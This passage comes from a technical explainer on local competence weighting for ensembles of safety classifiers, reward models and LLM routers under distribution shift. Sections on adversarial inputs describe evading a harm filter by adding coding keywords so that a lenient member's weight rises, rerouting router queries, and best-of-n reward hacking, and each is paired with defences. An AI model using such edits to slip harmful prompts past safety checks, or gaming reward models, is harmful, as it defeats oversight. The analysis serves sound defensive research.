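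Operators often cap large weights. In the example, capping the weights at 2 and rescaling them to average 1 would give A an accuracy of 0.825 and B an accuracy of 0.869. Those are the accuracies for a mix with 50% coding prompts, so the cap reduces noise but undoes part of the correction. Cortes and colleagues warn that capping does not always improve results.

### What a new mix does to local weights

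An accurate local estimate needs no importance weights, because c_m(x) does not depend on how common x is. If all 50 neighbours of a new prompt are coding prompts, each has a weight of 3, and B's weighted record is (3 × 45)/(3 × 50) = 0.90, the same as its unweighted record. The weights cancel whenever they are nearly constant across the neighbourhood.

The same point holds for models in general. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that, with enough data, importance weighting helps only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters fits the truth. Tian gives the reason, which also goes back to Shimodaira, in the course slides *Lecture 3* (2024). A setting that fits the truth has the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore on average over any mix. Pooled weights are in effect a model in which a member is equally competent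 everywhere. That model is wrong, so the best single figure for competence depends on the mix. A cluster average has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since the mix can change inside the cluster.

#### Settings tuned where labels are dense

Real local estimates contain error, and a new mix of inputs can move most of the traffic to places where the error is larger. With L = 1, the best neighbourhood in the running example has about 113 labels. If the labels around some other kind of prompt are only a sixteenth as dense, a neighbourhood there needs four times the radius, in two dimensions, to include the same number of labels.

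| Total error allowance, L = 1 | Labels as dense as in the example | Labels a sixteenth as dense |
|---|---|---|
| 113 neighbours | 0.181 | 0.451 |
| 28 neighbours | 0.226 | 0.361 |

An operator who tunes the neighbourhood size on the labelled set will choose a size near 113, because most labelled prompts lie in dense areas. If the new mix is mostly prompts from sparse areas, that size makes the allowance a quarter larger than necessary. Even with a size chosen for sparse areas, the allowance is twice as large there as in dense areas.

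Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, turns this into a rule. For a Lipschitz function in d dimensions, the best number of neighbours, k, at x grows as (n × p(x))^(2/(2+d)), where p(x) is now the density of the labelled inputs around x. In two dimensions the exponent is 1/2, so if the density is a sixteenth as high, the best k is a quarter as large. The method estimates the density from the distance to a few of the nearest labelled inputs, then sets k separately for each input, and it needs no information about the new mix. If the operators also have some labels from use, the method chooses a separate k for each set, and the set that is denser at x automatically has more influence on the estimate.

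The choice of representation can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one embedding gives gap estimates with a mean squared error of 0.010 on ordinary prompts and 0.040 on coding prompts, and another gives 0.014 and 0.028. On the labelled mix, the first embedding looks slightly better, at 0.0160 against 0.0168. With 60% coding prompts, it is worse, at 0.0280 against 0.0224. Operators who know the new mix can avoid this by multiplying each held-out error by w(x) before comparing settings.

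#### A reward-model router on new data

Experiments with reward models suggest how much a change of data can reduce performance. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) trained a router on about 50,000 labelled response pairs to pick one of four reward models for each new pair. They tested it on held-out pairs from one of the training collections and on RewardBench 2, keeping only pairs that at least one of the four models judged correctly.

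| Pairs judged correctly, % | Familiar collection | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 81.43 | 87.65 |
| Majority vote of all four | 83.17 | 85.64 |
| Router | 90.31 | 87.92 |

The router's lead over the best single model fell from 8.9 points to 0.3, or about eight of the 2,939 pairs. Results also varied widely by subject. On mathematics, the router was right on 86.8% of pairs, while one of the four models alone was right on 90.1%. On instructions with precise requirements, the router did worse than three of the four. Wu and Lu attribute the weaker result to the limited size, variety or coverage of the training pairs. Labellers for the two collections may also have differed in what they counted as the better response, in which case competence changed along with the mix.

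### When some inputs have no labels

Importance weighting requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input met in use must also occur in the labelled set. Suppose that 5% of prompts in use are in Spanish but none of the labelled ones are. For a Spanish prompt, p(x) is zero, so the weight is infinite and there is no labelled result to apply it to. The reweighted average therefore leaves those prompts out.

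Operators can still calculate how much the missing Spanish labels could matter. If the other 95% of prompts keep the 40:60 mix, B leads by 7.5 points on them. B's lead across all prompts is then at least 0.95 × 7.5 − 5 = 2.1 points, if A is always right and B always wrong in Spanish, and at most 12.1 points, in the opposite case. B therefore stays ahead however the two perform in Spanish, and this would hold until Spanish prompts reached about 7% of the total. Narrowing the range requires either Spanish labels or an assumption that links Spanish prompts to the others.

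#### Overlap in many dimensions

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* describes missing overlap as typical of modern high-dimensional problems. To see how it arises, suppose that every input feature follows a bell curve, that the features are independent, and that the new mix moves each average by 0.3 standard deviations. One such feature gives d₂ = exp(0.3²) = 1.09, and because the features are independent, their d₂ values multiply.

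| Features that move | d₂ | What 2,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1,828 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 813 |
| 100 | 8,103 | Less than one |

Together, 100 features leave the two populations with almost no overlap, even though no single feature would look alarming on a chart. The features of a real embedding are not independent, so overlap usually shrinks more slowly than this, but adding features can never make exact overlap easier to achieve.

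The solution is to weight on fewer features, such as whether a prompt is about coding. This assumes that, among prompts that share the remaining features, either competence is constant or the mix has not changed.

#### The limits of reweighting without overlap

Ben David, Lu and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that assuming covariate shift alone is not enough to guarantee successful adaptation. They also show that reweighting can greatly improve results on one task and badly damage them on another when the available data look the same for both.

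Suppose that requests for data analysis become common in use, but the labelled set has none and the embedding places them nearest to coding prompts. An operator who reweights towards the nearest labels will give coding prompts more weight and switch from classifier A to classifier B. If B is right on 90% of the new requests and A on 70%, the switch gains 20 points on them, but if the figures are reversed, it loses 20. The labels and the unlabelled prompts are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which case is real.

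### How far smoothness can replace overlap

Even full overlap does not make it possible to learn which member is better on each input. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, study a setting that seems generous: covariate shift holds, and some rule in a small, known class makes no errors on the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, a set of slides, gives the exact bound. Even if no importance weight exceeds 2, no method can reach an error rate of ε with probability 1 − δ on every such task unless the labelled and unlabelled inputs together number at least

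√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

where N is the number of possible inputs. With a trillion possible inputs and ε = δ = 0.1, that is about 775,000. There are far more than a trillion possible prompts. Samples much smaller than the square root of N seldom contain the same input twice, so without smoothness almost nothing connects the labelled inputs to the ones in use. Most of the required inputs can be unlabelled, which makes the result less discouraging where N is small.

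The theorem does not affect the corrected accuracies of 0.80 and 0.875, which are averages over groups.

Smoothness removes the dependence on N. Ben-David's slides include a guarantee for a rule that copies the label of the nearest labelled input. If the labels satisfy the probabilistic Lipschitz condition, with φ(L) as the share of exceptions, the expected error rate in use is at most

2 × (lowest possible error rate) + φ(L) + 4L × (√d/C) × n^(−1/(d+1))

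where C is the smallest ratio of labelled to in-use probability across regions of the space. C is 1/3 if the largest weight is 3. With L = 1 in two dimensions, the last term is 1.35 for 2,000 labels, which is no guarantee at all, and 0.17 for a million. An operator should take the form of this bound more seriously than its numbers: with smoothness, the labels need to be near the inputs in use but need not coincide with them.

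#### Partial overlap

Between full overlap and none, labels may exist near an input but become scarce as one looks closer. Kpotufe and Martinet measure this with a transfer exponent γ. Around every input x met in use, and for every radius r on a scale from 0 to 1, the ball of radius r must satisfy

labelled probability of the ball ≥ constant × in-use probability of the ball × r^γ

If importance weights have an upper limit, as in the 60% example, γ is 0. If label density falls to zero at some point, in proportion to the distance from that point, while inputs in use are spread evenly, γ is 1. If part of the in-use population has no labels around it, γ is infinite. γ also depends on which population the labels come from. Labels from a broad population can serve a narrow one, with γ equal to the difference in their dimensions, but labels from the narrow population are of almost no use for the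 broad one.

For a Lipschitz function and inputs that cover their space fairly evenly, Kpotufe and Martinet prove that n old labels are worth about n^((d+2)/(d+2+γ)) labels from use. In two dimensions and ignoring constants, 2,000 old labels are worth:

| Transfer exponent γ | Equivalent labels from use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 437 |
| 2 | 159 |
| 4 | 45 |
| Infinite | 1 |

When γ is large, even 200 new labels can be more useful than the whole old set. Unlabelled inputs do not improve these rates, even in unlimited numbers, but they show where labels are missing. Kpotufe and Martinet extend an earlier method to use them this way. Their method requests a label for an input seen in use only if fewer than half of its nearest inputs are already labelled or chosen for labelling. It repeats this check at several neighbourhood sizes and reaches nearly the best possible rate without knowing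 γ.

The transfer exponent γ is a worst-case measure, because one sparsely labelled spot can determine its value for the whole population. *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression* (Pathak, Ma and Wainwright, 2022) instead integrates a ratio of ball probabilities over the inputs. A rare sparse spot then has little effect, and the resulting error rates are sharper.

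Zamolodtchikov also averages, and the theory covers inputs with no upper limit, such as prompt length. Suppose that competence changes smoothly with length, and that lengths in the labelled set follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 words. If the mean length in use is 150 words or less, the squared error of a local estimate falls at the usual rate for one dimension, n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of labels. If the mean is 300 words, the rate drops to n^(−1/3), so eight times as many labels halve the squared error instead of quartering it. The variance of importance weights becomes infinite once the mean length in use reaches 200 words, while local estimates still improve slowly with more labels.

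### When competence itself changes

These corrections all fail if c_m(x) is different in use. Reweighting old results cannot reveal such a change, because they all reflect the old competence.

A change in labelling standards is the clearest cause. Suppose a new policy reverses the correct verdict on 10% of coding prompts, independently of which ones B gets right. B's competence on coding prompts falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, although B and the prompts are the same. Operators can correct for this by relabelling the old prompts under the new policy and comparing the new labels with the members' stored verdicts.

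The policy in training (the language model that learns from the scores) can change both which responses occur and what score a reward model should give them. Some reward models score a partial solution by the policy's chance of completing it correctly. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* that such scores are too high when a weaker policy takes over.

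**An omitted variable** can make competence appear to change when only the mix has, as with the two requests about exploiting a server that shared a vector. If v stands for the recorded features of an input and z for something that they leave out, competence given v depends on the shares P(z | v):

c_m(v) = Σ P(z | v) × c_m(v, z)

Suppose a tenth of the labelled coding prompts are harmless requests for help with security testing, and the operators record only whether a prompt is about coding.

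| Share of correct verdicts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | 88% | 27% |
| Other coding | 68% | 97% |
| All labelled coding prompts | 70% | 90% |

In use, coding prompts rise to 60% of the total, and half of the coding prompts are now about security testing. B's accuracy on coding prompts drops to 62% and A's rises to 78%. To the operators, both classifiers seem to have changed. After correcting with importance weights of 0.5 and 3, the operators still estimate overall accuracy at 87.5% for B and 80% for A, so they switch to B. The true figures are 70.7% for B and 84.8% for A.

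Recording the missing variable restores the assumption of fixed competence but makes the estimate less precise. Security-testing prompts make up 2% of the labelled set and 30% of use, so each gets a weight of 15. The value of d₂ rises from 2 to 5.2, which means the 2,000 labels give about as much precision as 385 equally weighted ones, down from 1,000. The estimate for 30% of the traffic now rests on 40 labels. Overlap becomes harder to achieve with every added variable, even though fixed competence becomes more plausible.

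### Label shift

Under label shift, the proportions of the careful labels, P(y), change while the distribution of inputs within each label, P(x | y), stays the same. This would happen if more attackers arrived but sent the same kinds of attack as before. Covariate shift fits better when users turn to new subjects and the right verdict on each prompt doesn't change.

The difference between label shift and covariate shift matters for ambiguous inputs. Suppose that 10% of labelled prompts are unsafe, but 30% of those with a certain vector are. B flags every prompt with that vector, so its competence there is 0.30. If unsafe prompts rise to half of all prompts under label shift, the odds that a prompt is unsafe are multiplied by nine. At this vector they go from 3:7 to 27:7, and B's competence rises to 0.79. An operator who assumed covariate shift would have left it at 0.30.

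The correction for label shift weights each labelled input by its label instead of its features. An unsafe prompt gets a weight of 0.50/0.10 = 5, and a safe one gets 0.50/0.90 = 0.56. Because neighbours can have different labels, these weights do not cancel within a neighbourhood as importance weights do under covariate shift, so local estimates need correcting too. With the new weights, the unsafe share at this vector is (5 × 0.30)/(5 × 0.30 + 0.56 × 0.70) = 0.79, the correct value.

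If each input has only one defensible label and the representation keeps everything that determines that label, label shift is a special case of covariate shift, because a prompt that was certainly unsafe stays certainly unsafe however common unsafe prompts become. The two assumptions lead to different results only where labellers disagree or where the representation does not distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones.

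## Inputs selected or designed to exploit the weights

The weights often help determine the mix of inputs, but corrections for covariate shift assume that the mix changes for reasons unrelated to the weights. For example, a language model in training moves towards responses that the reward ensemble scores highly, and a user whose harmful request is blocked can reword it until it passes. Errors in the weights then make the inputs they affect more common.

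Suppose the weights are badly wrong on 1% of inputs. A random input falls in that set 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of n independent candidates does is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

or 15% for 16 candidates and 92% for 256. If the error inflates the score enough to put such a candidate on top, a system that keeps the highest-scoring of 256 responses returns one of its own mistakes 92% of the time. For random inputs, an error on 1% of them could cost at most one percentage point of accuracy. Responses to a single prompt tend to resemble each other, which usually makes the real figures lower than for independent draws.

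Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from a language model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this method returns only what the model could already produce, so its ability to find a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces one and on the number of draws. Someone who designs an input is not limited to what the model could produce.

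Selection also makes old labels less informative. When the highest-scoring of n responses is selected, a response whose score has rank u, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), gets an importance weight of n × u^(n−1). The average squared weight is d₂ = n²/(2n − 1). For estimating average accuracy on the selected responses, 2,000 labels on ordinary responses are about as informative as 2,000/d₂ labels on selected ones, which is about 240 when n is 16 and about 16 when n is 256.

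### Why the highest score tends to be an overestimate

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the winner's curse to best-of-n. The winner's curse is that the highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated the item's value. Similarly, each score in best-of-n reflects both quality and error, so picking the highest score selects for overestimates as well as quality.

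*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the part due to error. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the best-scoring of n candidates is overrated on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κₙ

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real quality, and κₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, so that h² is 0.5 and σ is 1.41. The best of 16 then appears 2.5 points better than average but is only 1.25 points better. The best of 256 appears 4 points better and is 2 points better.

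Quality keeps rising with n in this model because the errors have the same spread everywhere. With local weights, the spread varies because some neighbourhoods have far fewer labels than others. Suppose 16 responses are equally good. Fifteen have score errors with a standard deviation of 1, and one, in a sparsely labelled neighbourhood, has an error with a standard deviation of 3. That one gets the top score about 28% of the time, compared with 6% if all the errors had the same spread.

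Local weights also create score differences between candidates that pooled weights would not. Suppose A scores a response 0.30 and B scores it 0.90. With B's pooled weight of 0.44, the combined score is 0.56, and the response loses to one that both members score 0.65. In a neighbourhood where B's weight is 0.72, the combined score rises to 0.73 and the response wins. If B has overrated it, best-of-n has selected a response for which the weights favour the more lenient member. Operators can prevent this by setting the weights once per prompt, but the weights then can't use any information about competence in the responses.

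Khalaf and colleagues prove that as selection gets stronger, true quality either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. The harmful case is a rise followed by a fall. Ordinary optimisation therefore has a mildly adversarial effect even when nobody intends an attack. Using an ensemble reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, according to work reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

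*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in simulated robots. A controller proposed several movements, and a checker with deliberately introduced errors chose among them. In one test, the checker rejected every movement it predicted to be unsafe. On the same saved decisions, it still chose 95 unsafe movements when given 5 candidates and 161 when given 75. It had predicted that these movements were safe, so no filter based on its predictions could have caught them.

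Selection still helped on average. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of checker error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect checker cut it to 4.5%, so the faulty checkers achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement. In one task chosen to illustrate the problem, violations rose from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates went from 5 to 50.

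#### Forecasts made from the same estimates

The winner's curse also affects operators who use estimated competence to predict how well their weights will work. Consider two members that are equally good everywhere, with 50 labels in each neighbourhood and the sampling error of the running example. Always choosing the member with the better local record appears to raise accuracy by 2.8 points, but the real gain is zero.

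Using separate labels for choosing and forecasting removes this sampling effect, but it may not be enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes a simulation in which no rule for placing refugees in cities could beat random assignment. A standard method that uses a predictive model still forecast employment gains of around 60%. Bastani and colleagues also prove that large false gains can occur even when the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on average and the samples are separate. The cause is bias that hardly matters on past data but grows when a new rule changes which cases the model has to predict. Local averages have this kind of bias because they pull each input's estimate towards its neighbours.

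### Edits that change a member's verdict

The simplest deliberate edit that can defeat local weights changes a member's output without changing the input's meaning. The member's competence on the new wording may then be far below its record on the old wording.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of edit to test items for reward models. The edits were not tuned to any model and were meant to preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking of the responses. They lowered the accuracy of all ten leading reward models tested, in many cases to below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing only the format of answers to mathematical problems could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

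The edits also changed which model was best. Among the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original items was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 kinds of edit. In those cases, an ensemble that weighted the models by their original accuracy would have given the most weight to the wrong one.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in stability. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward-model configurations on four responses to each prompt, with every prompt worded in three ways. The most accurate, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, picked the better of two responses 70.0% of the time and gave the four responses the same ranking under all three wordings in 58% of cases. Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank the four responses together, was almost as accurate, at 69.8%, but gave the same ranking under all three wordings in only 16% of cases.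 Weights based on accuracy alone would be nearly equal for these two models.

Some reward models give much steadier scores. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Rephrasing changed their scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. But one of them usually still gave a high score when the solution belonged to a different question, so a steady score can still be wrong.

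### Edits that change the neighbourhood

An edit to an input can change the system's decision without changing any member's verdict, by moving the input to a neighbourhood where the members have different weights. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, added mathematical or coding keywords to queries on other subjects. This sent an average of 98% of the queries to a different language model.

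The routers in the study seemed to respond to topic more than difficulty. The main router sent every simple arithmetic question to the stronger model, although the weaker model could also answer them. It sent only 4% of a set of harmful requests to the stronger model and the rest to the weaker one, which was much easier to manipulate. The study tested trained routers, not nearest-neighbour rules, but a nearest-neighbour rule could have the same weakness if its embedding groups texts mainly by subject.

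In the running example, the log-odds rule gives B a weight of 0.36 on ordinary prompts. Suppose A gives an ordinary but harmful prompt a 0.80 probability of harm and B gives it 0.30. The combined probability is 0.62, and the system blocks the prompt. If adding a few coding terms places the prompt among the coding prompts, B's weight rises to 0.72 and the combined probability falls to 0.44. The prompt then passes, although neither classifier's score has changed.

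When the weights are positive and add up to one, the combined score always lies between the members' lowest and highest scores, so no choice of weights can reverse a unanimous decision. When the members disagree, the result depends on the weights, and an input edit that can move almost all the weight can determine which member's decision the ensemble adopts. A weighting rule that is sensitive to such edits can therefore make the ensemble sensitive to them too, even if the members' scores barely change.

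### Weak spots close to trusted inputs

An input can also be close to trusted examples but in a region where competence is much lower. For example, B flags harmless security-testing requests because of the word "exploit".

A distance alarm flags inputs far from the labelled ones, so it misses an attacker's input that lies at an ordinary distance. The smoothness bound is the usual safeguard against this kind of error, but an attacker looks for inputs that break it. If 3% of random prompts are exceptions to L = 1, then 16 independent prompts have a 39% chance of including at least one exception, whereas an attacker who has found one can use it every time.

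*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) suggests that such inputs may be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. The study trained a classifier on the reward models' ordinary hidden states to tell original texts from rewordings that had reversed a model's preference. The classifier was right 68% to 82% of the time on a truthfulness dataset, but only 51% to 56% of the time on a harmlessness dataset, which is close to guessing. A simple distance in the same representation is unlikely to do better than a classifier trained for the task.

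The information could be recovered with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites hidden states as a long list of features with few active at once. Using these features raised detection accuracy on the harmlessness data to between 92% and 95%. Correcting the scores with them restored the right preference in 21% to 82% of reworded pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Detection was therefore more reliable than correction, but it required training on examples of the rewordings.

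### What neighbourhood size does for robustness

*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) defines a classifier's robustness radius at an input as the distance to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. The paper proves that if the number of neighbours k stays fixed and labels near the input are uncertain, this radius shrinks to zero as labelled data is added.

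More labels create more separate small neighbourhoods around the input. In each one, the k labels have some chance of all being positive and some chance of all being negative. With enough neighbourhoods, both cases occur near the input, and one of them gives a different answer from the original.

The same thing can happen to a rule that picks the member with the better local record. Suppose that throughout the coding prompts, B alone is right on 24% and A alone on 4%, the same rates as among the 50 neighbours. B's true lead is then 20 points everywhere, but A has the better record in about 6% of neighbourhoods of seven labels. Among 50 such neighbourhoods with no labels in common, there is a 95% chance that at least one favours A. With 50 labels per neighbourhood, A has the better record in only about one neighbourhood in a thousand.

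Wang and colleagues also prove that a much larger k solves this problem in the limit. With n labels in d dimensions, nearest neighbours become as robust as the best possible classifier if k grows at least as fast as √(d × n × ln n). The table compares this k with the one that minimises ordinary error under a Lipschitz condition. Both columns ignore constants.

| Neighbours for 2,000 labels | Lowest ordinary error | Robustness guarantee |
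|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 45 | 174 |
| 10 dimensions | 4 | 390 |

A neighbourhood of 390 is a fifth of the labelled set, so weights based on it would be much closer to pooled ones. Wang and colleagues leave open whether such a large k is necessary. The guarantee also applies only where the best possible rule is itself robust, so it does not help if competence really drops sharply nearby.

As an alternative, they remove labelled points that conflict with a confident local majority, then use the single nearest point that remains. This beat the standard method on two of three datasets and did slightly worse against small edits on the third. In those experiments, a majority counted as confident if over 95% of neighbours agreed. B's record of 90% would not qualify, which suggests the method suits clean class labels better than records of competence.

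### Attackers who cannot see the weights

Inputs can still exploit the weights when the weights are secret, because best-of-n selection and training against a reward ensemble need only the final scores. Wu and colleagues also did not tune their edits to any model, and they expect tuned edits to do more damage.

Secrecy makes deliberate attacks harder. Wang and colleagues found that attacks built without knowledge of the classifier or its training data were less effective than attacks with full knowledge. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) reports that some edits developed on open routers also redirected queries at a commercial router, while others had no effect. An ensemble of public models with weights set on a public dataset would be easier to imitate than one with private labels.

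An outsider also learns something from every blocked or accepted request, so limiting the number of attempts helps. For example, 16 random tries find a 1% weak spot much less often than 256 do. The limit doesn't stop users from sharing a weak spot once they find it.

### Defences and their costs

#### Capping how far a weight may move

Operators can cap how far each local weight can move from its pooled value. With two members, the combined score then changes by at most the cap times the difference between their scores. With more members, it changes by at most half the sum of the absolute weight changes, times the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

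Suppose B's weight must stay within 0.10 of its pooled value of 0.44. The harmful prompt disguised with coding terms then gets a combined probability of at least 0.80 − 0.50 × 0.54 = 0.53, so the system still blocks it. But the disputed coding prompt from the original example is blocked only if B's weight exceeds 0.60. Under the cap, its combined probability is at most 0.47, so it passes even if B is right. The cap therefore limits the damage from bad local weights but also reduces the benefit of good ones.

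Without a limit, weights can become extreme even without an attack. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, fitted one set of weights for four language models to their results on 200 school mathematics problems. In one case, one model's weight rose from 1 to 35.0 while another's fell to −9.4, so the system preferred answers to which the second model assigned low probability. These weights raised accuracy from 44% to 64%, so they worked well on similar problems, but they made the system depend heavily on one model. The method includes an optional penalty on large weights.

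#### Smoothing the weighting rule

A smooth rule limits how much the weights change when an input moves a short distance. In the example, B's weight rises from 0.36 to 0.72 between ordinary and coding prompts, which are 0.3 apart on average. If the weight rises evenly, an edit that moves the input by 0.05 changes B's weight by 0.06. When the members' scores differ by 0.50, this changes the combined score by 0.03.

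Larger neighbourhoods and wider kernels make the rule smoother. Replacing one neighbour changes a member's record by up to 14 points when there are seven neighbours and by up to 2 when there are 50. But smoothing also adds bias wherever competence changes quickly. And it only limits how much the weights change over a given distance in the representation, while adding a few words to a prompt can move the prompt a long way in that representation.

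#### Randomising the choice

Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ × score). It almost always picks the top-scoring candidate when λ is large, and ignores the scores when λ = 0. Khalaf and colleagues propose tuning λ to maximize true quality, which requires some trusted measurements of quality.

In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, well-chosen settings raised the share of tasks completed safely from 48.7% to 53.0% under one kind of error and from 47.8% to 52.2% under another. With noisy position estimates, the share rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%, and no setting was best in every case. Recalibrating the weights given to safety and progress was even less reliable. It helped greatly on one group of tasks but worsened both safety and completion under one kind of error.

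Random weights can make a single attack less predictable, but repeated attempts remove much of the benefit. If a harmful prompt passes 20% of the time and each attempt uses newly drawn weights, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time.

#### Training members on rewordings

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to score a response and its paraphrase similarly by penalizing the squared difference between the two scores. The table compares its accuracy with that of a model trained in the usual way.

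| Accuracy, % | Original items, usual training | Original items, robust training | Edited items, usual training | Edited items, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of edits, but it lowered accuracy on the original items in every category. On safety, the robust model lost less accuracy when the wording changed, but it was still less accurate than the standard model on both the original and the reworded items. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

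Robust training makes the members' outputs more stable, but it does not stop an edit from changing the input's neighbourhood. It also changes the members' competence, so operators have to run the retrained models on the labelled set again before setting new weights.

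## Deciding when local weights no longer apply

Many inputs outside the labelled set's coverage come from ordinary users working with a new subject, language or file format. The labelled set has no examples near these inputs, but the usual formulas still produce local weights for them. Operators therefore need a separate measure of how far an input lies from the labelled examples, and a rule for giving up local weights as that distance grows.

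### Why the estimators give no warning

A nearest-neighbour rule always returns k labelled inputs, however far away they are. Suppose a prompt arrives in a language that the labelled set lacks, and its 50 nearest labels lie at a mean distance of 0.50 instead of 0.06. If B alone was right on 12 of them and A alone on 2, the rule gives B the same lead as before, 0.20, with the same sampling half-width of 0.136. Only the bias allowance changes, from 0.06 to 0.50 at L = 1, so an operator who doesn't calculate it sees the same result for both prompts.

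A Gaussian kernel estimate fails in another way. It divides by the total weight, so only the ratios between weights matter, and the ratio for labels at distances d₁ and d₂ is

exp((d₂² − d₁²) / (2h²))

With a bandwidth h of 0.05, a label at distance 0.02 has 1.3 times the weight of one at 0.04. If the two nearest labels are at distances 0.50 and 0.52, the nearer one has 59 times the weight of the other. Far from all labels, the estimate is therefore close to the result on a single label, either 0 or 1. Under the log-odds rule, a member that happened to be right on that label can outweigh all the others combined.

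Dividing the weights by their total hides the problem. Before the division, the label at 0.50 has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²², which would have been a clear warning.

### Signals of novelty

The simplest signal that local weights no longer apply is the distance to the k-th nearest label, or the mean distance to all k, which already appears in the error bound. Both depend on k. If the labelled set has 30 prompts in Spanish and k is 50, a new Spanish prompt has at least 20 neighbours in other languages. The distance to the 50th can then be alarmingly large even though 30 relevant labels are close by.

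Kernel mass avoids this by adding up the weights without dividing:

N(x) = Σ K(dᵢ/h)

A label at distance zero counts as one effective neighbour, and a distant label counts as almost none. With h = 0.05, 50 labels at a distance of 0.06 count as 24 effective neighbours, at 0.10 as 7, and at 0.30 as practically none. In contrast, the effective sample size used with importance weights depends only on how evenly the weight is shared, so 50 labels at a distance of 0.50 would still count as 50.

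Kernel mass also has a weakness, because many distant labels can add up to the same total as fewer close ones. About 180 labels at distance 0.10 have the same mass as 50 at 0.06, but their bias allowance is two-thirds larger.

Density estimation fits a distribution, such as a mixture of bell curves, to the labelled vectors and treats inputs with a low density as novel. This can wrongly flag inputs that are only rare, because prompts from a small group have a low density even if the group has enough labels to show which ensemble member is better.

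Disagreement among the neighbours' results is not a reliable sign that local weights no longer apply. If B was right on some neighbours and wrong on others, its competence may change sharply nearby, or it may be steady at 0.70. Distant neighbours can also agree perfectly. When Torti and colleagues held out a family of questions, most of each question's neighbours came from one other family, so their results could look consistent but be irrelevant.

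Another option is to compare the members with each other. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses the largest gap between any two reward models' scores for the same response. The models start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders. They should give similar scores where the training data provide good support, and are likely to diverge elsewhere. Operators can discard responses with a large gap, even if one of the models happens to score them correctly.

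Disagreement between members has two drawbacks as a signal that local weights no longer apply. The members may have trained on plenty of Spanish text even if the operators have no Spanish labels, so they may agree on a prompt for which no local record exists. The members also disagree on familiar inputs, which is why local weights are useful. In the running example, A and B gave different verdicts on 14 of the 50 neighbours, so an alarm based on disagreement would go off for 28% of familiar coding prompts.

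Agreement among the members does not prove safety either. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, point out that if every member makes the same mistake far from the data, the ensemble makes it too. But when the members agree, the choice of weights doesn't matter, because positive weights cannot reverse a unanimous verdict. Operators who only want to know whether to trust the weights can therefore limit the distance check to inputs where the members disagree.

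### Feature collapse

Distance, kernel mass and density all depend on the representation. A network that learns to separate a few classes can discard information irrelevant to that task. It may then give a novel input almost the same vector as familiar ones, a problem known as feature collapse. Liu and colleagues mention a weather chatbot, which is trained only on weather questions but can be asked about anything. If the network places an unrelated question among the weather questions, distances in that space cannot be used to tell them apart.

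The problem also occurs with routers for language models. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) notes that queries outside a system's subjects can look like valid ones, and that confidence scores often become unreliable when the data change. A distance check also misses inputs that people deliberately build to look familiar.

#### Networks that preserve distance

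One remedy is to train the network so that its vectors keep a minimum distance between different inputs. In the usual form, a two-sided Lipschitz condition limits how much the network f can shrink or stretch distances:

L₁ × d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × d(x, x′)

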